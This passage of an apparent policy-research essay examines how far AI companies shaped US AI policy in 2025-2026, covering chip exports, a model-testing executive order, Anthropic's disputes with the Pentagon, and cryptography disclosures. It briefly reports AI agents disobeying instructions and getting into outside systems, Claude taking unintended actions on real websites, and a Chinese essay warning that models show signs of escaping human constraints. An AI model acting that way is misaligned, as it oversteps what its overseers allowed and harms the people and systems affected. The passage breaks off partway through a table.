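In July, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model but also defended distillation in general. Kratsios wrote that its legitimate form "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. This defence was consistent with the companies' earlier statements. Anthropic had called distillation "widely used and legitimate" in February, and the Frontier Model Forum had also taken care not to discourage authorised uses.

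The administration differed from Anthropic on open models. Anthropic had warned that releasing a distilled model for anyone to download multiplies the danger. The administration kept supporting open-weight models, which many American businesses use because they are cheap, and tried to confine its accusations to covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", but the administration would probably have been quicker to impose penalties, and more worried about open models, if it had adopted Anthropic's whole position.

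Later in the year, the companies acted on their own. In October, Anthropic reported new defences that it said had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%. Zhou reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next major model. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November could delay it further by restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. In its work on distillation, IAPS had recommended considering such access, but the rule closes a gap in the chip controls that would have mattered even if nobody were copying models.

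### Which documents would settle it

The public evidence of company influence is strongest for the text of the House bill and the State Department's choice of names. It is weaker for NSTM-4, which shares a phrase with Anthropic's post but also has details the post lacks. There is hardly any evidence of influence on penalties, since the administration mostly held back when the companies asked for more.

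An early draft of the bill would be the best evidence of where its list of warning signs came from. If a draft from January 2026 already included the development-schedule test, Anthropic's post can't have been the source, though a private conversation might have been. If the test first appeared in March, in an email from a company lobbyist, the company was almost certainly the source.

How much the companies shaped NSTM-4 depends mainly on what Kratsios's office had on file when he wrote that the government "has information". If the file held intelligence reports from 2025 on MiniMax and Moonshot, the government would have known the facts without the companies, which would have contributed some vocabulary and perhaps some urgency. If it held mostly OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's indicators, the companies would have supplied the facts too. The dates on the drafts would also matter, because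 the February reports would have influenced the memorandum much less if officials began it in January to prepare for the Beijing summit than if they began it in March.

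## Who prevails when companies disagree with the government or with each other?

When the White House accused Chinese labs of copying American models, it mostly wanted what the AI companies wanted. This made the companies' influence hard to detect, because when a company asks for what officials already favour, the outcome is the same whether or not officials listen to it. Disagreements are more informative. Suppose that in the invented chip example the Commerce Department had publicly defended a threshold of 100 in February, then adopted the company's figure of 60 in June. Officials who had settled on 60 in January would probably not have defended 100 a month later, so the reversal would make it more likely that the company's letter changed their minds.

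Disagreements between companies also help measure influence. Nearly all large AI companies have lobbyists and meet senior officials, so when two of them ask for opposite things, access alone can't explain which one gets its way.

A company can win a policy dispute without having influenced the outcome, because officials disagree among themselves and the company may have backed the faction that was going to win anyway.

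### Nvidia and chip sales to China

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese customers and made it weak enough to comply with the Biden administration's export controls. StratNews Global's *US Clears Nvidia Chip Exports To China After CEO Meets Trump* puts the lost sales at $8 billion in one quarter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent the next three months trying to get the decision reversed. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of a New York Times article. In July he met Trump and soon afterwards announced that the administration would let Nvidia sell the H20 again (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump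 to sell AI chips*). The Commerce Department began issuing licences in August.

This is better evidence of influence than most, because officials had restricted the same chip in April against Nvidia's wishes. Huang told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by Windows Central, "I don't think I changed his mind," and described his job as informing Trump about technology. But an executive who has just won a favour from a president has good reason to let the president take the credit, and the information Huang gave Trump may itself have changed the decision.

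Trade policy could explain the reversal without Huang's lobbying. The restriction came at the height of a tariff war with China, and the reversal came during a truce, when the United States could offer China chips. Some White House officials also favoured selling chips abroad before Huang courted them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Huang may have helped these officials prevail within the administration or affected when they did, but the timing fits the trade explanation about as well as it fits his lobbying.

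In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 in return for the 25% payment. Nvidia still didn't get everything it might have wanted. Trump had suggested he was open to selling China a downgraded version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer line of chips, but key cabinet members opposed it. Anthropic had argued for tighter controls throughout, and it lost on both the H20 and the H200.

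Congress nearly restricted the same sales by law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 for an annual defence bill containing the act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote is poor evidence of support for the act, because senators had put the act in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act, which would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Nvidia opposed it and argued that no American customer was going without chips. In December, lawmakers left the act out of the final bill.

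Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December. Tom's Hardware reported the visit together with the news that lawmakers had rejected the act, so the visit probably came too late to matter much. Sacks had been urging Republican senators to drop the act since at least September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), which says the administration feared the act would undermine its strategy of selling American chips around the world. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) points out that the House version of the defence bill had never included the act. White House opposition might well have been enough to defeat it. If Nvidia had influence, it was probably earlier, on the White House's position. Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of lobbyists, so having the White House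 as an ally seems to have mattered more than having access to it.

Nvidia's position in Congress then weakened. By July 2026, senators planned to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the next defence bill, despite significant opposition from the technology industry, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. One of the three would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in early December.

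The Commerce Department also acted against Nvidia's commercial interests. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026, the department issued a rule restricting chip sales to such data centres and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Huang had resigned four days before the rule came out. He had acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). His resignation can explain, at most, why the rule came out that week, because four days is not long enough to write a rule like this one. This makes his departure a poor test of whether Nvidia's influence depended on his rapport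 with Trump, whereas a senator's retirement can serve as a natural experiment on the influence of former aides who work as lobbyists. The rule could also help the Commerce Department answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

The rule also fits a pattern in the government's own decisions. When the department made it easier to export the H200 to China in January, it kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies buying from most other countries, according to the Federal Register (2026). In May, it issued guidance confirming that Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries needed licences too, Quartz (2026) reported. Officials seem to have been willing to allow open sales to China, under licence and for a payment, while blocking purchases through third countries. A government with that policy would have given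 Nvidia a win in January and a loss in November even if it had ignored every company. Anthropic got a result it favoured in November, but its long-standing advocacy doesn't explain the timing.

### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

The executive order on testing frontier models divided the AI companies. Officials began work on it after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with alarming hacking abilities, in April 2026. Under the draft, developers could have chosen to give the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured this, while other companies wanted a much shorter period. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* lists Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among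 the invited executives. Some were already travelling to Washington when he called off the signing.

The best-documented contact with Trump before the cancellation was a call from Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Officials had still briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday, he began to object that a future administration might make the voluntary reviews compulsory in practice. He called Trump on Thursday morning without warning White House staff, according to Politico reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

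Musk and Meta dispute reports that Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop Trump's AI executive order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post reported that they and Sacks convinced him not to sign. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta said that Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Phone records would show when they spoke. Several news outlets credited the two men, but those outlets relied on anonymous sources who may have been the same people.

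Even if Sacks did stop the signing, this was not obviously company influence. He is a technology investor, but he was also a trusted adviser whom officials had briefed on the draft. Semafor reports that the campaign against the order worked because it appealed to officials already in the government who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

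Trump said that day that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Both explanations are credible, since Trump had been promising American dominance in AI since January 2025. But neither explains the timing, because he presumably also hated regulation on Wednesday, when his staff still expected him to sign.

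Sacks's call explains the timing. He warned Trump that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China, which is close to what Trump then told reporters. However, Trump may have paid little attention to the text until the day of the ceremony, and he could have disliked it on his own.

Twelve days later, Trump signed nearly the same order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive it. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had meanwhile told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump felt there was enough "industry buy-in" for a 30-day period and approved the order that night.

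WIRED's account is the best evidence that companies influenced the length of the review, because it reports that Trump considered their consent before he approved the number of days. It also reports that companies pressed him to sign something, so their influence may have made a review more likely as well as shorter. Politico called the change the AI industry's "latest victory" (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026), but at least two leading companies had been content with 90 days.

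Headlines overstated what Sacks got. The May draft already included a disclaimer that it did not create mandatory licensing, and the signed order kept both the disclaimer and the voluntary system that he feared would become compulsory. Shortening the review did little to address that fear. If his call caused the postponement, it delayed the policy by 12 days and may have led to the shorter review.

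The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. News reports said the draft's 90 days ended at a model's public release. In the White House text of the signed order, the 30 days end at the release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier. If a developer shared a model with selected banks 45 days before its public release, the government could have it up to 75 days before the public, and the cut would be only 15 days. Trusted partners had access to Mythos from April, and Anthropic still hadn't released it publicly in June. If the draft's 90 days also ended at the release to partners, and reporters simplified this, the cut was 60 days. A researcher would need to compare the wording of both texts before using the number of days cut to measure anyone's influence.

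Bargaining within the government could explain the result even if no company influenced it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing models, and intelligence agencies wanted that role. TechCentral.ie describes Wiles and Bessent as a middle camp that advocated voluntary early access. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a CSIS analysis, describes the 30 days as a likely compromise between security-minded officials and others more sympathetic to industry's concerns. Major developers already let Commerce test their models, so they had little to lose from the order. The length of the review is therefore a poor measure of how much influence they would have over a binding review.

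### Anthropic against the government

Anthropic had fewer allies in the White House than the companies in the Nvidia and testing disputes. Early in 2026, it wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was still in a legal fight with the administration over the contract when it announced Mythos in April, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

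The government did not adopt Anthropic's terms as general policy. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so one company's refusal had limited effect. In June, NSPM-11 limited what suppliers could do to military AI systems.

Anthropic may still have influenced policy, but in a way that left it worse off. If officials wrote those limits because of its refusal, P₁ − P₀ in the definition would be large, but P₁ would be further than P₀ from what Anthropic wanted. Measuring preference attainment would show only that Anthropic lost. However, armed forces have an obvious reason to stop any supplier from switching off their software, and they could have wanted the same limits without the dispute.

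The government also fought Anthropic over who could use Mythos. In the spring, the White House reportedly blocked the company from giving more organisations access, citing national security. It applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI was sharing that model more freely. Tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos, which makes Kahn's comparison of the two useful. If officials cared only about hacking ability, they would probably have treated the models similarly.

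The difference could mean that officials were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. But Mythos came first, and Anthropic itself had publicly warned how dangerous it was. The company may have persuaded officials of the danger and so led them to a decision it didn't want.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the testing order, Anthropic said it was giving another 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned the same day that the order gave the director of the NSA so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic. Just over two weeks later, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the European Commission still planned to meet the company in San Francisco that week, but the US government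 now had a say in what Anthropic could offer.

The suspension shows the risk of judging companies' influence by a single document. The June order ruled out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licensing, which looks like a success for companies that feared regulation. But the government then forced a company to withdraw access to two models. In September, Trump wrote on social media that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and boasted of having stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). A developer that got all the wording it wanted in the order would still have been exposed to those powers.

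Anthropic lost these disputes in the short term, but not every loss was permanent. It released a newer version of Fable in November. Officials might have eased the restrictions because Anthropic persuaded them, because it added safeguards, or because other companies' models had caught up and made the restrictions pointless.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step framework for pacing AI development to give people more time to manage the risks. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. This was an unusually strong signal from the industry, because the heads of rival companies seldom agree in public on something that could cost them money.

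The leaders of four frontier developers called for an AI slowdown, and Trump rejected it within days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On social media, he described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His rejection suggests that the leaders of frontier developers cannot set policy just by agreeing with each other.

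Huang and Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. They had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Their approach prevailed at the White House lunch on 29 September. Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'*) and announced the voluntary accord.

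Later reporting showed who had shaped the accord, which the guest list for that lunch couldn't. According to accounts by Semafor and Politico, relayed in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The one-page accord asked AI labs for four layers of safety controls, with no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign.

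Zuckerberg's influence on the wording of the accord therefore looks large, and the evidence for it is better than for almost any other text in these disputes. He may have had almost no influence on the government's decision not to regulate, because Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks before the lunch and already wanted companies to police themselves. Having the accord to point to might have made it easier for Trump to resist something stricter, but the accord alone doesn't show whether he would otherwise have given way.

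In early November, Trump sounded slightly more flexible. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The companies are one possible cause of the shift. Their September call could have worked slowly, by making it respectable for Republicans to worry about AI. But Trump didn't endorse any pause or waiting period, and he would probably have adopted some part of the framework if Amodei's arguments had persuaded him.

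Events are another possible explanation. Before Trump's September outburst, news outlets were already reporting that AI agents had disobeyed instructions and got into outside systems, and those reports didn't soften him. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. That disclosure might have moved him when the earlier reports hadn't, though it would be a strange kind of company influence, since Anthropic was disclosing its own failures.

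The election fits the dates better. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November midterms, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump could have seen the political danger before the result. In a May poll of Republican voters, which Kahn cites, 79% supported government safety testing before release and 87% supported letting the government block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Public opinion can't be the whole explanation either, because Trump had resisted it since May.

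Diplomacy is at least as plausible an explanation for Trump's softer position. Bessent had wanted since June to explore a joint framework for advanced AI with China, according to WIRED. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. While preparing for that meeting, he would have had trouble insisting that AI needed no guardrails. The election and the summit both explain why he softened in November rather than September, which the executives' call doesn't. The companies may still have made a small contribution.

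### Which disputes become public?

| Dispute | Who wanted what | Outcome | Best evidence of company influence | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, 2025 | Nvidia: sales to China. Anthropic: tighter controls | Restricted in April, allowed in July | Reversal after Huang's campaign | Trade truce with China |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon: priority for US buyers. Nvidia: no such rule | Left out of the defence bill | White House took Nvidia's side | Administration's own export strategy |
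| Remote access to chips, 2026 | Anthropic: tighter controls. Nvidia: more sales | Restricted in November | Weak | Existing policy on sales through third countries |
| Testing order, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: an order. Other companies: a shorter review | Postponed, then signed with 30 days, not 90 | Trump considered "industry buy-in" | Compromise between officials |
| Military use of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic: limits on use. Pentagon: any lawful use | Anthropic designated a supply chain risk | Possible backlash in NSPM-11 | Ordinary military caution about suppliers |
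| Access to Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Anthropic: wider access | Suspended for foreign nationals in June | Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos | Officials' own security assessment |
| Slowdown, 2026 | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk: slower development. Huang and Zuckerberg: self-policing | Rejected in September, slightly softer tone in November | Zuckerberg drafted the accord | Trump's prior views, then the election and the summit |

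A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading. Disputes become public when private talks fail, when somebody leaks, or when one side thinks publicity will help, and all of these are related to who is winning.

Suppose a company disagrees with officials 20 times in a year. It settles 12 disagreements privately and gets its way in nine of those. The other eight become public because neither side will give in, and the company wins two of them. Its success rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%, but anyone who relies on the news will put it at 25%. A company with very good private access might hardly appear in the news.

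Press coverage can also overstate companies' influence, because a story about billionaires telephoning the president is more likely to get written than one about an assistant secretary who read a company's letter and ignored it. Another draft order, which would have created a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies, got much less attention than the one Trump postponed in May. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft.

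All of these disputes also took place under one president, who takes calls from executives and reverses decisions quickly. The same companies might have had less success with a government that decided through long interagency reviews, or more if they could supply the technical evidence those reviews depend on.

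## How can company influence be separated from a government's own reasoning?

In nearly every dispute between AI companies and the Trump administration, officials had their own reasons to act as they did. A trade truce could explain the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and an election and a summit could explain why Trump softened his tone. If those reasons were enough, the companies had no influence, however hard they tried. One way to test this is to look at what officials thought and did before the frontier AI companies had lobbyists in Washington.

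### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that China was using such chips to build weapons and to speed up military decisions. The rule, which is still the basis of American chip policy, is the best evidence that officials can adopt an ambitious AI policy without frontier AI companies pressing for it. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any lobbying until 2023, when each spent less than $300,000.

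Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, didn't get the policy it wanted either. When officials told it in August 2022 that it would need licences for its best chips, the company warned investors that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk.

U.S. officials were concerned about China before the rule. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2019 the Commerce Department blacklisted several Chinese AI companies over surveillance in Xinjiang.

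Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, says he reached his view of the technology from inside government. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that very powerful AI was coming soon and that the trend had been clear from the White House. His account deserves some weight because he took part in the decisions. But officials rarely say that a company changed their minds, and they may not know who first supplied a fact in their briefing papers.

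Buchanan's earlier writing is better evidence, because lobbying that began in 2023 can't explain it. His 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treated computing power as one of three ingredients of AI progress and considered export controls as a way to limit a rival's supply.

### The commission that Eric Schmidt chaired

Companies were advising the government on AI long before 2023, and much of their advice never counted as lobbying. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it until it closed in 2021. Its 15 members included the heads of Oracle (Safra Catz) and Amazon's cloud business (Andy Jassy), as well as senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google.

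In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. Nineteen months later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of such equipment to China.

The October rule only partly matched the commission's proposals. It restricted AI chips far more broadly than the commission had proposed, and it took effect before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to similar limits. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead, which had been the commission's goal, was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". However, he was speaking at a conference hosted by an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work, and officials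 were still in close touch with the people who ran the commission.

Self-interest poorly explains the commission's advice on chipmaking equipment, which did little for Oracle or Amazon. It better explains the commission's call to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, since researchers would spend some of that money on cloud computing. Historians may be able to learn more because a federal judge ruled in a privacy group's lawsuit that the commission had to release records and hold open meetings.

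OpenAI had spoken to Congress even earlier, when its co-founder Greg Brockman testified at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016. Three of the other four witnesses later joined the commission. Lobbying disclosures don't cover testimony, so they don't include Brockman's appearance.

Company research also reached Washington. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Washington analysts often cited this figure when they argued that computing power mattered. CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had also given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, so its grants are not company influence, but they do mean that some future officials and some of OpenAI's researchers belonged to overlapping networks well before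 2022, and may have reached the same conclusions for that reason.

How far back to set the baseline depends on the question. To learn what Anthropic's March 2025 letter changed, a researcher can start from US policy at the end of 2024 and ignore where that policy came from. A researcher who wants to know whether the United States would treat AI as a contest with China if technology companies had never encouraged it to would have to go back at least to 2016, and might not find any period when officials were thinking about AI without industry's help.

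### When governments run their own tests

Officials no longer have to take a company's word for what its models can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The institute built a series of such networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and did not deliberately plant a way into this one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favored the models, which ran with their cyber safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and had extra access at the start because of a setup error.

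Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. This is mild evidence of independence, because officials who had adopted OpenAI's expectations would have had less reason to be surprised. The NCSC then told organisations to reassess their resilience, advice it could have given even if no company had asked it to worry about AI.

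American officials have also acted on their own tests, sometimes against a company's interests. Government specialists had been testing Anthropic's Mythos since April 2026, and the results caused serious concern before the administration restricted the model in June, according to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which relays a report in The Economist. Some analysts thought that political disagreements with Anthropic also played a part. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a model's launch. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement, which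 the companies presumably didn't ask for, to a secret regulatory regime.

But a government that tests models still needs companies to supply them. The British institute depended on OpenAI for versions without safeguards, and says only that it expects to test other labs' models in future. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA wants access to all advanced models and already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Companies can affect what officials learn by choosing which models to submit and when. For example, a company might submit its most alarming model early if it wanted stricter rules, or delay if it wanted to be left alone.

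Congress depends on companies even more, because it has no laboratory to test models itself. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the dangers of their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The staff could question the companies but couldn't rerun the tests. They also can't count on getting the government's results, because under the June executive order the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If the public never sees those assessments, it will have trouble telling whether a decision was based on them or on a company's briefing.

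### The cryptography disclosures

In December 2026, the government publicly acknowledged learning from the labs about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), credited "Frontier SI companies" with disclosing discoveries that weaken some systems now in use. Three days later, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government.

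Officials rarely name their source in public, but here they did, and the source agrees with them. Even so, the labs did not start the policy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for switching to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. A requirement to use quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases was also due to take effect on 1 January. P₀ was therefore a government already changing its cryptography. The disclosures probably changed the urgency and date of the warning, which VandeHei reports came sooner than even the companies had expected.

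The NSA might already have known about the weaknesses. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published it, and their work stayed secret until 1997. VandeHei writes that the labs' progress "spooked" the NSA, which could be because the discoveries were new to the agency or because private companies had found weaknesses it already knew about.

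The case also shows how easily outsiders can pick the wrong source. Otto linked the NSA's warning to papers on another kind of cryptography that Anthropic had released earlier that week. The company, subject and timing all fitted, but the labs later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to those papers.

The government learned of the problem from the companies but chose its own response, which was to ask them to pause the research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, though VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The labs' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies therefore seem to have influenced what officials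 knew without controlling how they responded. Scoring the whole episode as a win or a loss for the companies would hide that difference.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said afterwards that the government was right to make such decisions. He may have believed it, or he may have been accepting what he couldn't prevent.

The public statements are little help in separating company influence from the government's own reasoning, because the labs and officials planned together what to say. The NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and the labs later said much the same. The labs had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the two sides as coordinating to calm people's fears. Officials also hadn't entirely agreed among themselves. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic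 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice on the same day called the threat significant.

### The same warning in Beijing

Researchers can also estimate what officials would have thought without lobbying by looking at a government that the American labs don't lobby. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and they have no evident lobbying operation there. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has met Chinese officials, but mainly because he wants to sell them chips.

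In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A shorter article on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning on 27 November.

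This is decent evidence that a government can come to fear runaway AI without American lobbyists, and it counts against the theory that the fear exists only because the labs promoted it in Washington. It is much weaker evidence about any particular policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the essay as the journal's own view. The essay doesn't call for AI development to slow down, and it blames unnamed countries for repeated rounds of unilateral export controls. If people in Beijing and Washington share a fear but disagree about chip controls, the fear alone can't explain the controls.

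The comparison would be stronger if the two countries had reached their views separately. In 1889, the statistician Francis Galton raised a similar objection to a study of marriage customs. Two societies with the same custom are not independent evidence if one borrowed it from the other or both inherited it from a third.

People in China and America who worry about AI have read many of the same things. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good's 1965 article, though jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". In October 2026, Chinese media carried *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), an interview in which a French AI governance specialist attributed an estimate of a 20% risk from AI to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists American officials also hear about.

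Some of this shared material comes from the companies. In January, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue on superintelligence. Its second speaker, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023 as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. That July, he and Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI, with China's ambassador present. *Qiushi*'s claim that models are escaping constraints may also rest partly on American labs' published accounts of their own models misbehaving.

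Chinese companies may have influenced Beijing as well. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has discussed self-improving AI. Beijing therefore hears from its own AI companies, even if it rarely hears from American ones.

### Putting odds on the clues

Since no single clue settles such cases, researchers need a way to say how much each one should change their minds. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a clue would be if the company had influenced the policy with how probable it would be otherwise:

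new odds = old odds × P(clue if influence) / P(clue if no influence)

The illustrative figures below are for an invented case in which a company asks for a chip threshold of 60 and the government adopts it. They start from even odds that the company made a difference.

| Clue | Chance if influence | Chance if no influence | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule repeats a phrase from the company's letter | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
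| An internal memo says the company's cost estimate changed the office's advice | 40% | 1% | 40 | 40 to 1 |

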